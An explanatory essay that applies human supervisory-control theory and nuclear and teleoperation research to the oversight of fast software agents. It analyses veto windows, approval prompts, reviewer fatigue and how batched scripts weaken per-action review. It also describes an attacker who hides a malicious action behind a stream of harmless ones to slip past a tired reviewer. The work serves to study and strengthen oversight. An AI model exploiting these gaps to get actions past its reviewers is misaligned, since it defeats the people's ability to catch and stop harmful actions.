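# Human supervision designed for slow machines, applied to software agents that act in seconds

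## What supervisory control is and what it assumes about time

In supervisory control, a person sets a machine's goals and monitors it while a computer does the moment-to-moment work. A pilot who enters a cruising altitude into the autopilot and then watches the instruments is a supervisor, unlike one who is flying by hand. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory from the 1960s onward, first for mechanical arms that people operated remotely through a signal delay, and later for aircraft, power stations and chemical plants.

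People now use the same arrangement for software agents, programs in which a language model pursues a task by operating other software. An agent can delete records, send messages or buy things within seconds, and it can do several of these at once. The supervisor usually has some power to refuse or stop an action, and people justify giving agents access to real accounts and data partly by pointing to this veto. Whether the veto still works at software speed is largely an empirical question, but interpreting the evidence requires some of the older theory, especially its assumptions about time.

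### The supervisor's job

The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff work out the details and then summarise the results for the manager. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) puts a computer in the place of the staff and gives the term a strict sense and a broader one. In the strict sense, which covers software agents, the computer closes a control loop by itself, sensing the state of the process, acting, sensing the result and acting again, with only a blanket authorisation from the person. In the broader sense, the computer may do no more than translate the operator's commands into detailed movements or condense data for a display. The two can look identical to the supervisor, who sees and acts through the computer in both cases.

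Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer behind much of this theory, divided the supervisor's job into five functions. The supervisor plans what the machine should do, teaches the computer the plan ("instructing" in the 1984 report), monitors the automatic operation and makes small adjustments, intervenes to override the computer when something goes wrong, and learns from the episode to plan better next time. A small adjustment shows its effect after a short delay, an intervention leads to new instructions after an intermediate one, and experience informs the next plan after a long one. The diagram in Sheridan and Hennessy's report uses these three labels but doesn't say how long the delays last. That is reasonable for a scheme meant to cover both ships and nuclear plants, but it leaves open how short a "short" delay has to be.

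In supervisory control, one person may oversee many low-level controllers. Sheridan and Hennessy acknowledge that such a person cannot be aware of every event, or weigh every factor in a decision even with all the information available. They therefore say the system should present the information a decision needs and no more, in the most understandable form; alert the supervisor to conditions that may need attention, such as failures; and suggest courses of action, or at least show where the alternatives are likely to lead. How closely the supervisor checks the automation also depends on how trustworthy it appears, whatever its actual reliability. An operator who doubts it spends extra time checking its low-level functions.

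The theory also left the fastest responses to machines. According to the same account, electronics in the nuclear plants of the early 1980s triggered the main safeguards against extreme abnormalities, such as the insertion of boron rods, while the human supervisor took the follow-up actions and managed the less threatening failures. This division reflects the fact that some harms arrive too fast for a person to respond, and it works because engineers could identify those harms in advance.

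### Ten levels, and the wording of the sixth

The best-known product of this tradition is a scale of ten levels of automation, which ranks arrangements by how much the computer decides and does before, or without, asking the person. It goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the rewording that many later writers reproduce. In paraphrase it runs:

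1. The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It cuts the options down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then carries the recommendation out.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
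9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts by itself and ignores the person.

The same paper separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A coding agent that reads a whole project without being asked, but waits for permission before it changes a file, has a high level of automation for gathering information and level five for carrying out actions.

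On level six, the computer acts unless somebody stops it. Later writers usually quote the 1978 report as having the computer inform the human "in plenty of time" to stop the action, while the 2000 version has "a restricted time to veto". The wording had changed by 1992, since Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, takes the "restricted" version from a 1992 work by Sheridan. The lowest level also changed. According to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the lowest level in 1978 had the human do everything until the computer took over to carry out the decision, whereas on the lowest level of the later list the computer does not help at all.

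If the usual quotation of the 1978 phrase is faithful, the difference in wording matters. "Plenty" is relative to what the person needs, so a system that leaves too little time is not a level-six system. "Restricted" means only that the time runs out, so a half-second countdown fits the later description but not the earlier one. The new wording probably doesn't reflect a change of doctrine, since Sheridan had a hand in both versions and the later list is a condensed table. But the condensed table is the version in circulation, and under it a system counts as having a veto even if nobody could use it.

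The veto window is the time between telling a person about an action and the action taking effect. Reaction time is the time a supervisor needs to notice, understand, decide and carry out a stop. It is easy to underestimate because people tend to picture only the last part, pressing a button. In Inagaki's example of an engine failure during take-off, highly trained pilots who know exactly which alert to expect have one or two seconds to recognise it, analyse the situation, decide whether to abandon the take-off, and pull back the throttles.

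*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also criticizes the scale, arguing that a single line from human control to computer autonomy makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. It proposes two separate dimensions, so that a designer can aim for high levels of both human control and automation. The objection is fair, and the single line also hides the dimension of time. Only the sixth of the ten levels mentions a length of time. Two systems can both be at level six, one with a window of an hour and the other with a window of a second, and give a person very different degrees of control.

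### Consent and exception

Designers of cockpits and control rooms call the divisions of authority on either side of this line management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent (level five), the machine acts only after the person agrees. Under management by exception (level six), the machine acts unless the person objects, and the person attends only to what looks abnormal. From level seven upward, the machine has already acted by the time the person can object.

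In practice, when a supervisor is slow or distracted, the work waits under consent but goes ahead under exception. Inagaki accordingly draws the boundary of human authority between the two. At level five or lower the human keeps the final say, while level six already violates the principle that the human should have it. That seems too strict when the veto window is long enough for a person to step in, but it is accurate when the window is shorter than the person's reaction time.

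Management by exception can still be justified. Inagaki's example of level six is a system that keeps combat aircraft from flying into the ground. The computer warns the pilot to pull up. It does not intervene if the pilot pulls up hard, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and pulls up itself. Waiting is dangerous here, and an unnecessary climb does little harm compared with a crash. With a software agent, waiting is usually safer than acting. If an agent is about to delete a set of customer records while its user is at lunch, waiting an hour only delays the work and is the safest option available. The argument for the aircraft system does not apply in such a case. Designers who put agents under management by exception do so mostly to save the user's time and attention.

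Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki, in a study that Inagaki summarises, simulated a substep of an emergency procedure for a nuclear reactor at automation levels five, six and seven, with various assumed reliabilities for the operator and the automation. Level six minimised the expected time to finish the sequence. Level seven, at which the computer acts and then reports, put the least mental workload on the operator. The study modelled workload rather than measuring it in people, but it suggests there is pressure to remove the veto wherever a supervisor has to stay ready to use one, because waiting to object is itself work.

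### How a software agent acts

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that include one or more AI models and take actions within an environment. The language model inside such a system only produces text. An ordinary program around it does everything else, and the two work in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove inactive customers from a database. The program sends the model the request and descriptions of the available tools, such as one that runs database commands and one that sends mail. The model outputs either an answer to the user or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command, change a file or use an outside service. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The loop ends when the output contains no tool call.

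Because the program stands between the model and the database, it can ask the user to approve a call before carrying it out. This approval prompt is management by consent, at level five. The program can also run calls without asking while the user watches, ready to press a stop key, which is management by exception. If each call runs as soon as the model requests it, there is no veto window and the user can only prevent the next call. Feng and colleagues name their own five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They argue that the developer chooses the level and that the choice does not follow from the model's capability, so a very capable agent can still be required to ask before every step.

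They also separate autonomy, the extent to which an agent runs without its user, from agency, which depends on the tools it has. Their example is an agent that runs many calculations in the background, unwatched, with a calculator as its only tool. It has high autonomy but can do little harm. A veto is at risk when an agent both runs unwatched and has tools that change things in the world.

An agent can get further ahead of its user by starting subagents and by batching its tool calls. Subagents are additional copies of the loop that each work on part of the task, and they can run in parallel. Some systems let the model send many calls together; more simply, the model can write a short script and ask to run it. In the database example, a five-line script could delete four thousand customers. The user would see a single approval prompt showing the script, and approving it would allow every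 deletion. The prompt would not show whether the list of inactive customers was right.

Objecting too late does more harm when the action is irreversible, meaning that nobody can practically undo its effect. Examples are a deletion without a backup and a message that has reached its recipient. The same command can be reversible or irreversible depending on the context, since a deleted file can be restored from a full version history but not if it was the only copy. The text of a tool call often doesn't show which case applies, so a user who reads every call carefully may still not know whether the action can be undone.

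*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) examines how far Sheridan's five functions survive in this setting. Planning and teaching become writing the task, the configuration and the limits, and learning becomes inspecting the work afterwards. Monitoring and intervening happen while the agent acts, which is where the paper locates the trouble. Its running example, a thought experiment, is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence: it sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines requests, at dozens of items an hour. She could keep up with that pace, but if she reviews each item as it comes, she gains nothing by delegating. If she looks only at overall patterns, she sees too little to protect what she cares about, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. Monitoring can therefore fail even when the agent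 is no faster than its supervisor.

### Four assumptions

The simplest case of supervisory control in Sheridan and Hennessy is a lift. The operator sees a passenger about to enter while the doors are closing automatically, and presses the button that reverses them. This veto works because the doors take longer to close than the operator takes to see the passenger and reach the button. It also helps that there is only one set of doors to look after, the doors can reverse, and the passenger is in plain view. Much of the theory's case for a human veto depends on larger machines resembling the lift in these respects.

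The assumption about speed is that the supervisor can react quickly compared with the time harm takes to develop. Tanks fill, ships turn and reactors heat up slowly enough that a person often has time to think, and where there isn't time, engineers have installed automatic safeguards. An agent's tool call may take full effect in a fraction of a second. Requiring consent removes this problem by holding the action until the person answers, however long that takes, but it relies more heavily on the assumption about numbers.

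A veto over individual actions assumes that the actions are few enough for the supervisor to look at them one by one. Sheridan and Hennessy did not assume that a supervisor could do this for every event in a plant, as their remarks on awareness make clear. An operator who opens a few valves in a shift can consider each. A user who faces a stream of approval prompts, or one prompt that stands for thousands of operations, may be unable to look at each action, or may find that doing so takes more effort than the work is worth.

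A veto also assumes that someone can stop a running action or undo its effect. Lift doors close gradually, and stopping them at any point does some good. A single database deletion has no useful halfway point. Stopping a batch of four thousand deletions halfway saves two thousand records, but the deleted ones come back only if a backup exists. Speed matters much less where undoing an action is easy and complete, because a supervisor who objects an hour late loses only that hour.

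The last assumption is that a deviation produces a signal the supervisor can notice. Management by exception cannot work without one, because a person who attends only to what looks abnormal needs a prompt such as an alarm, an error message, a failed test or a question from the agent. Bainbridge (1983), writing on automated industrial processes, described the classic arrangement as one in which the human operator takes over in abnormal conditions, which presupposes that the operator can learn that conditions have become abnormal. In a physical plant, a thermometer keeps measuring the temperature whether or not the controller is working properly. Baum and colleagues note that Sheridan built his framework for systems of this kind, with a clear ground truth. By contrast, a database that receives a valid command to delete the wrong customers deletes them and returns the same success message it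 would have returned for the right ones.

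## How reaction time, speed and numbers decide whether a veto works

To veto an action, a person has to finish objecting before the action takes effect, and has to object to the right action. People fail at these two things for different reasons, so each needs its own probability. Let $T$ be the reaction time and $W$ the veto window. Then

$$P(\text{veto works}) = P(T < W) \times P(\text{correct judgement, given } T < W)$$

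In the database example, the first factor is the chance that the user reaches the stop key before the deletion runs, and the second is the chance that she notices that the list of inactive customers is wrong.

### Time required and time available

Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, split the problem the same way when they estimate how often the operators of a power station will fail at a task. Their formula is

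$$P = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability that the task requires more time than the operators have, and $P_c$ is the probability that they make a mistake when they have enough time. The chance of success, $1 - P$, is the same product as above. A shorter window can lower both factors, because fewer people finish in time and the NRC includes in $P_c$ the extra mistakes people make under time pressure.

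Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, an earlier edition of this method, show how to calculate $P_t$. Both times vary from one occasion to the next, so the analyst gives each a probability distribution and works out how often the time required exceeds the time available. If both distributions are normal,

$$P_t = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{available}} - \mu_{\text{required}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{available}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{required}}^2}}\right)$$

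where $\mu$ is a mean, $\sigma$ a standard deviation and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. In their example the operators have 30 minutes, give or take 3, and need 20 minutes, give or take 2. The result is about 0.0027, or one failure in 370.

The time available is simpler for a software agent, because the designer can set the countdown exactly. Suppose, for illustration, that reaction time averages 30 seconds with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The second factor, correct judgement, has been measured in at least one study. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people approved 55% of unsafe requests on an ordinary approval prompt and 24% on the best of four screens, so with the best screen they judged unsafe requests correctly about 76% of the time.

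| Veto window | Chance of reacting in time | Chance that the veto works, at 76% correct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2% | 2% |
| 20 seconds | 16% | 12% |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 38% |
| 45 seconds | 93% | 71% |
| 60 seconds | 99.9% | 76% |

Increasing the time from 30 to 60 seconds doubles the chance of success. Adding more time gains almost nothing, because judgement then limits success to 45% with the ordinary prompt.

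The table probably overstates the supervisor's chances of vetoing in time. Xing and colleagues advise against using a single normal curve when people fall into distinct groups, such as experienced and barely trained crews. Users of agents also fall into two groups, those who are watching and those who are not. If a user is away from the screen a third of the time, every figure in the last column drops by a third, and only a veto window longer than her absence makes up the loss.

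Nuclear analysts can check their estimates of time required. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) lists structured walkthroughs, times recorded in training exercises and interviews with experienced operators as sources, and warns that a single figure can hide differences between crews. No such sources support the 30 seconds in the table.

### No credit for the first minutes

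Engineers at nuclear power stations estimate the time operators have to act by simulating how long the plant takes to cross a safety threshold if nobody intervenes. Regulators do not let designers count on people in the fastest cases. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that safety systems should start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, and that the plant should need no human action during that time.

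An American standard, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), makes a similar division. It gives minimum response times that determine whether a designer may leave an action to operators or must automate it. An action that meets them receives "credit", meaning the safety analysis may rely on it. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants should validate and track such times.

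The ONR's clock starts when the plant alerts the operators, which may be some time after the fault began. They then have to detect the problem, diagnose it, plan a response and carry it out while protection can still work. The 30 minutes is a design principle, and the guide states that it does not come from an analysis of how long operators need. It rests on the premise that people are most likely to err just after an event starts, when many alarms go off and nobody yet understands the situation.

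The NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. These figures were inputs to a 1982 cost-benefit estimate, which came with a warning that a closer analysis could shift the result by a factor of ten to a hundred in either direction. The NRC identified the issue in 1978 and closed it in 2000 without new requirements because it judged that better training, procedures and plant examinations had dealt with it.

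The British guide allows exceptions. A crane driver may get credit for reacting in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already in control of the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response is always to stop. Someone watching one agent with a finger on the stop key is like the crane driver in having only one response to make. But the guide also calls for a clear signal that a fault has begun and no conflicting demands. An agent that deletes the wrong customer records may give no signal, and a user with twenty agents has many conflicting demands.

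The 30-minute rule applies only to management by exception, because under management by consent the agent waits for an answer. Taken literally, the rule would not count a human veto as a safeguard for any action that takes effect in seconds, so the designer would have to require consent or use an automatic safeguard.

### Exposure

A late veto can still save part of a job. If $n$ agents each complete $r$ irreversible operations per second, the exposure is

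$$E = n \times r \times T$$

At 2 operations per second, an agent completes 60 during a 30-second reaction time, and twenty such agents complete 1,200. If the program delays each operation by $W$ seconds, none are carried out during the first $W$ seconds of the reaction time, and the formula becomes $E = n \times r \times (T - W)$, or zero when $W$ is longer than $T$. A 20-second delay cuts the 1,200 to 400.

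The figure of 1,200 assumes that one command stops all twenty agents. If the user has to stop them one at a time, taking five seconds for each one after the first, the last agent runs for 125 seconds and the total rises to 3,100.

A missing signal does more damage than a slow reaction, because $T$ starts at the first wrong operation, not when the user notices. If the database reports success for every wrong deletion, $T$ keeps growing until somebody finds out another way. At 2 deletions per second, one agent would remove all four thousand customers in about 33 minutes.

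The rate of 2 per second is also an assumption, and real rates vary widely with the tools an agent uses. Agents that click through web pages as a person would are slow. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, used 10 to 20 seconds per step, based on trial runs and earlier studies. At that pace, an agent completes at most three steps in 30 seconds, so a person who is paying attention has a fair chance of limiting the damage. An agent that sends commands straight to a database doesn't wait for pages to load.

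How much of the exposure counts as harm depends on whether anyone can undo it. Xing and colleagues let analysts reduce an operator's estimated error rate to account for the chance of a later correction, but only if there is a way back to the point of failure, a cue that something went wrong, a crew member whose job includes watching for that cue, and enough time left to act on it. They allow no such reduction for irreversible tasks. When an agent deletes data that has no backup, the first condition isn't met, and often the second isn't either.

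### One reviewer, many agents

Under management by consent, nothing runs until the person answers, so a refused request creates no exposure. But answering requests takes up the reviewer's time. Twenty agents that each ask a question every 45 seconds make 1,600 requests an hour. If each request takes 10 seconds to review, an hour of requests takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, to review.

Ten seconds per request is an optimistic guess. Hossain and colleagues recorded a median of 16 seconds for an ordinary prompt and 33 to 39 seconds for screens that showed the full evidence. At those speeds, reviewing the same hour of requests would take 7 to 17 hours.

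The effect of the excess requests depends on whether the agents keep working while they wait. If they keep working and sending requests, the reviewer answers 360 an hour and the backlog grows by 1,240 an hour. If each agent stops until it has its answer, the queue can never exceed twenty, but each agent gets an answer only every 200 seconds and does 45 seconds of work in between, so the fleet runs at less than a quarter of its speed. Under management by exception, the agents work at full speed, but about 78% of their actions go ahead without review.

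Robotics researchers reached a similar limit when they asked how many robots one person can supervise. They call the time a robot can usefully run without attention its neglect time, and the time the operator spends on it at each visit the interaction time. The largest number of robots one operator can keep busy, the fan-out, is roughly

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

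With 45 seconds of neglect time and 10 seconds of interaction time, the fan-out formula gives 5.5, so one operator can supervise five agents. With the 16-second interaction time that Hossain and colleagues measured, the number falls to three, and with 33 seconds it falls to two. Later versions of the formula give lower numbers because they also count the time a robot waits in the queue or waits for the operator to notice it. Fan-out treats a neglected robot as lost productivity, which is right for a rover that stops at an obstacle, but it leaves out what an agent may do wrong while nobody is watching.

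A filter can bring the load down. If a program passes only 1% of the 1,600 requests to the person and allows or blocks the rest itself, the person gets 16 an hour. At two minutes each they take 32 minutes, a little over half the hour. That looks comfortable, but requests rarely arrive at even intervals. If they come at random, a standard result for queues gives the average wait before a review begins as

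$$\text{wait} = \frac{\rho\, s}{2(1 - \rho)}$$

where $s$ is the review time and $\rho$ the share of the hour that reviews fill. Here the wait comes to about 69 seconds. A countdown would have to outlast that wait and the two-minute review that follows it, so a 60-second window would be useless even though the reviewer is idle for almost half the time.

The filter also adds a third factor to the chance that a veto works, the chance that a dangerous request reaches the person. If the filter sends the person nine in ten dangerous requests and the person judges 76% of those correctly, together they stop 68% of all dangerous requests. Both the nine in ten and the 1% in this example are assumptions.

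### A reviewer who tires

So far the reviewer has been equally careful with every request. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models one whose attention wears out. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score, runs the actions below a threshold and passes the others to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of catching a dangerous action, falls with the number of requests $\ell$ already handled:

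$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\big)$$

The reviewer catches everything in the first $C$ requests. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20% after forty more requests.

Turan ran this model on 125 actions of a coding agent, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. With a capacity of 50 requests, the safest policy sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% under full review. With a capacity of 10, the safest policy sent 64% to the reviewer and let through 56% of the dangerous ones, compared with 69% under full review.

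The extra requests do harm because most of them are safe, and they push some dangerous ones later in the stream, when the reviewer is already tired. This holds only if the guard's scores are better than chance. Otherwise, each further request would still give the reviewer at least a 20% chance of catching something, and the best policy under this formula would be to send them everything.

An attacker can exploit the same mechanism. In a second simulation, the reviewer has a capacity of 25 requests, and one malicious action follows a stream of harmless ones. A guard that sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions has sent about 44 requests after 50 harmless actions, and the malicious action then gets through about 40% of the time. With a guard that sends 26%, the attacker's success rate stays at zero until the stream reaches about 100 actions.

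Turan says that the fatigue curve is an assumption, not a measurement, and that the result follows from it. The curve also ignores elapsed time, so a reviewer who handles sixty requests over a week tires exactly as much as one who handles sixty in ten minutes, and rest doesn't help. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the percentages shouldn't guide anyone's settings until somebody fits the curve to real reviewers.

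### What batching does to the numbers

Batching tool calls can reduce the reviewer's workload. If the twenty agents pack ten operations into each script, the 1,600 requests an hour become 160, and at 10 seconds each the reviewer needs only 27 minutes. But this assumes that the reviewer takes no longer to check ten operations than one, which usually means not examining them one by one. Each wrong approval also releases ten operations instead of one.

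Batching operations into a script also gives the user a single veto window for all of them. If she approves a script that deletes the four thousand customers, she can then interrupt the deletions only with the stop key.

How much the stop key helps depends on how fast the script deletes records. At 2 records per second, a stop after 30 seconds saves 3,940 of the 4,000. At 200 per second, the script finishes in 20 seconds, before she has reacted. If it deletes all of them in a single database command, she can't stop it partway through.

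A script can also select what to act on after the user approves it. For example, it might query the database for every customer without a recent order and delete the results. The user approves the rule for selecting customers, but the list doesn't exist until the script runs.

### The price of waiting

A designer who wants to keep a veto over each action can give every action its own window. But an agent that performs 200 actions in sequence, each after a 60-second hold, takes 3 hours 20 minutes longer, and that delay may remove much of the reason for using an agent.

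If no action depends on another, the program can start all 200 countdowns together and lose only a minute. The reviewer then has an average of 0.3 seconds per action. If she needs 10 seconds for each action, reviewing them all would take over half an hour, so most of the countdowns would end before she got to them.

Holding only the irreversible actions shortens the delay. If 5 of the 200 qualify, holding them one after another adds five minutes and gives the reviewer a full minute for each. However, it is hard to identify those five from the text of the calls alone.

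### When to ask

Zhou and colleagues treat the frequency of questions as an optimisation problem. They first watched eight people use commercial agents, and found that when a result looked wrong people usually went back through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, explained the correction and waited for the agent to redo the rest. Their model looks for the check points that minimise the expected time all this takes. If the user last verified step $i$ and the next check comes after step $j$, the expected remaining time is

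$$T[i,j] = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{\text{ok}} \min_k T[j,k] + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_m \Big( D_m + t_{\text{correct}} + R_m + \min_k T[m-1,k] \Big)$$

The first term is the time the check takes. $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the probability that every step since the last check was right, in which case only the later steps remain. $P_m$ is the probability that the first mistake came at step $m$. The user then takes $D_m$ to find it and $t_{\text{correct}}$ to explain it, the agent takes $R_m$ to redo the work, and the schedule continues from the last good step. A computer solves the equation backwards from the end of the task and picks the $j$ with the lowest time at each point. Checking more often adds confirmation time but reduces the time spent finding mistakes and redoing work.

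In a test with 48 participants and simulated agents, the model's schedule cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks with early mistakes, which took about 29% less time. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower.

The inputs are better grounded than most in this area. The times for confirming and diagnosing came from a pilot study with ten people, and the researchers updated them during the main study. The agents' success rates came from trial runs and ranged from 87.5% to 93% per step. At those rates, an agent finishes a task of 8 to 16 steps without a mistake only about a third of the time. Under the same equation, a more reliable agent would need fewer checks. At 99% per step, it would complete a ten-step task about 90% of the time, and there would be little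 reason to interrupt it if only time matters.

The model measures harm only as lost time, which limits its use for a veto. The user inspects the state after a step has run, and the equation assumes that the agent can redo any step in a known amount of time. That assumption fails when the agent deletes something that has no backup. To prevent such a deletion, the user would have to check the planned action before it runs. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible harm to future work, and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

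## Experiments on operating remote machines through a delay

The user of an agent has to decide how much work to let the agent do before checking it. Operators of remote mechanical arms faced the same decision in the 1960s, because every check took several seconds however attentive they were. *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay* (Black, 1970) puts the round trip for a signal between the Earth and the Moon, through a relay satellite, at five to six seconds. An operator on Earth who moves the control waits that long to see the arm move on the screen.

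Delay does harm because people normally correct a movement while they are making it. Suppose a remote arm's jaws are two centimetres to the left of a block and the picture runs three seconds late. The operator pushes right, sees nothing happen and pushes further. By the time the jaws on the screen reach the block, the real ones are well past it. She pulls back and overshoots on the other side. According to McCandlish's *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (1967), people had guessed that a delay would make remote handling impossible. Sheridan and his MIT colleague William Ferrell found that it only slowed the work.

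### Move and wait

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, timed a simple handling task and concluded that, under certain circumstances, they could predict completion time with a delay from measurements independent of the delay. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied complex tasks using a "minimal manipulator" that could move in two directions and grasp. Without being told to, most operators made one movement without visual feedback, stopped, and waited for the picture to catch up before making the next. This move-and-wait strategy prevents overshooting because the operator never reacts to an out-of-date picture.

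It also makes the total time easy to predict. Black describes the relation in words, which amount to

$$T_D = T_0 + N(D + r)$$

where $T_D$ is the completion time with a delay of $D$ seconds, $T_0$ the time without one, and $N$ the number of waits. The small term $r$ covers the moment the operator takes to see that the arm has stopped and to start again, since Black found that each wait added slightly more than the delay itself. Ferrell got $N$ from runs without delay, by working out how many uncorrected movements the task needed.

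$N$ depends on how precise the task is. Ferrell found that it rises in a straight line with an index of difficulty,

$$I = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{distance moved}}{\text{tolerance at the end}}\right)$$

Halving the tolerance therefore adds a fixed number of waits, and so does doubling the distance.

McCandlish's data allow a check of the first formula. He simulated a two-fingered gripper on a computer screen. Three people, himself among them, used it to lift a block and lower it into a hole 0.07 inches wider than the block. Each completed ten runs at each of four delays. On average they took 84.5 seconds with no delay and 122.1 seconds with a delay of 3.2 seconds. Dividing the extra 37.6 seconds by 3.2 gives 11.7 waits, if $r$ is small enough to ignore. Keeping $N$ at 11.7 then predicts the times at the longer delays:

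| Delay | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 seconds | 178 seconds | 180 seconds |
| 12.8 seconds | 235 seconds | 259 seconds |

The prediction is nearly exact at a delay of 8 seconds and about 9% too low at 12.8. Two of the three people sent about 60% more commands at the longest delay than with none, so $N$ was probably no longer constant. McCandlish thought that the long waits, combined with the slow response of a gripper that behaved as if the block were very heavy, had irritated his subjects and made them perform worse.

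These times exclude failed attempts. If a subject crushed the block, knocked it over or hit the ground, McCandlish's program ended the run and the subject began again. The three subjects failed 4 of 34 attempts with no delay and 15 of 45 with a 12.8-second delay. Black likewise stopped any trial with a serious mistake and repeated it later. The formula therefore describes how much time caution adds, but an operator with only one block would care more about the failed attempts.

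Move-and-wait also depends on the task staying still while the operator waits, as the block and arm do. In a later study of remote surgery, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people following a path with an instrument began pausing between movements once the delay passed 1.5 seconds, which kept them accurate but slowed them down. When the experimenters then imposed a pace and a 90-second limit to stop the pausing, accuracy fell substantially at delays beyond 1.5 seconds, and some people could not finish.

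This limits how far the result applies to software. An agent under management by consent resembles the arm because it also waits. An agent that continues without waiting is closer to the paced task, and nobody can supervise it by moving and waiting, because the agent makes the next move itself.

### A more realistic arm

Ferrell's manipulator was rudimentary, so Black tested whether the results held for the kind of arm that laboratories used. His arm could move along and turn about all three axes, and it copied the operator's arm and hand motions with negligible tracking error. To create the delay, he ran one video tape from the supply reel of one recorder to the take-up reel of a second. The first recorded the camera's signal, and the second played it back 26.25 inches further along the tape. At 7.5 inches per second, the picture arrived 3.5 seconds late.

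Three students who had never used a remote manipulator each practised for four and a half hours. They then stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and lowered a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easy and a precise version, and each student did every version ten times with the delay and ten times without, for a total of 360 trials. Drapes blocked their direct view of the scene and white noise in their headphones masked the motors, so the delayed picture was their only source of information.

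All of them alternated between moving and waiting, again without being taught to. Their first movements were too large in every direction, and the overshoot shrank with practice. When Black plotted completion time against the number of waits, the points fell close to a straight line for every task and for each part of a task, as he had expected from Ferrell's work.

The delayed tasks took roughly ten times as long as the undelayed ones. Black calls the round figure a coincidence of the 3.5-second delay. At that ratio, a six-second job would take a minute and include about fifteen waits. The waits were concentrated in the delicate parts of the work. Students carried an object across the table in a few large, careless movements, then made many small ones to line it up, pausing after each. In every task, aligning and releasing the object took a larger share of the total time with the delay than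 without.

Waiting was also physically hard, because the students had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds at a time and even breathing moved it enough to spoil a fine alignment. Black recommended a brake that would lock the arm while the operator waited. The arm also gave no sense of touch. If a student lowered the jaws slightly too far, they pressed into the table so hard that they could not move sideways, and the student sometimes needed several cycles of moving and waiting to find out why.

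Feeding force back to the operator's hand makes a delayed system unstable. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, a survey of research needs for space, explains that a continuous force arriving late pushes the hand holding the control, and the push becomes a new, unintended command. He suggests feeding back only sudden or large forces, briefly, while the system cuts off the operator's commands, and then returning the control to where it was when the event began.

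### Routines at the far end

The operator waits repeatedly because they have to confirm each small movement. If a computer beside the arm can make these movements and check them with its own sensors, the operator can give one instruction for all of them and wait once. This was the argument for supervisory control of remote arms, and McCandlish tested it in the second part of his experiment.

He gave the simulated gripper three routines. "Grasp and lift" used touch sensors to centre the fingers on the block, then closed them and raised the block. "Lower and search" set the block on the ground, noted its height, and hopped it along until it came to rest lower than before, which meant it had reached the hole. "Lower and release" put the block down, opened the fingers and backed them away. The operator chose when to start each routine and could switch it off. While a routine was running, the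 operator's direct commands had no effect on the gripper.

| Operator and delay | Commands by hand | Commands with routines | Seconds by hand | Seconds with routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.B., no delay | 20.0 | 18.7 | 90 | 140 |
| K.C., no delay | 22.0 | 17.1 | 91 | 129 |
| D.B., 12.8 seconds | 30.3 | 20.5 | 210 | 207 |
| K.C., 12.8 seconds | 24.2 | 16.4 | 230 | 286 |

At the long delay, the routines cut the number of commands by about a third but saved no time. McCandlish had expected them to remove most of the waiting, but the operators still waited after each routine to check that it had worked. Both operators still found the task much easier with the routines, and D.B. objected when he had to go back to doing it by hand. With no delay, the routines made the job take about 50% longer, which irritated the operators.

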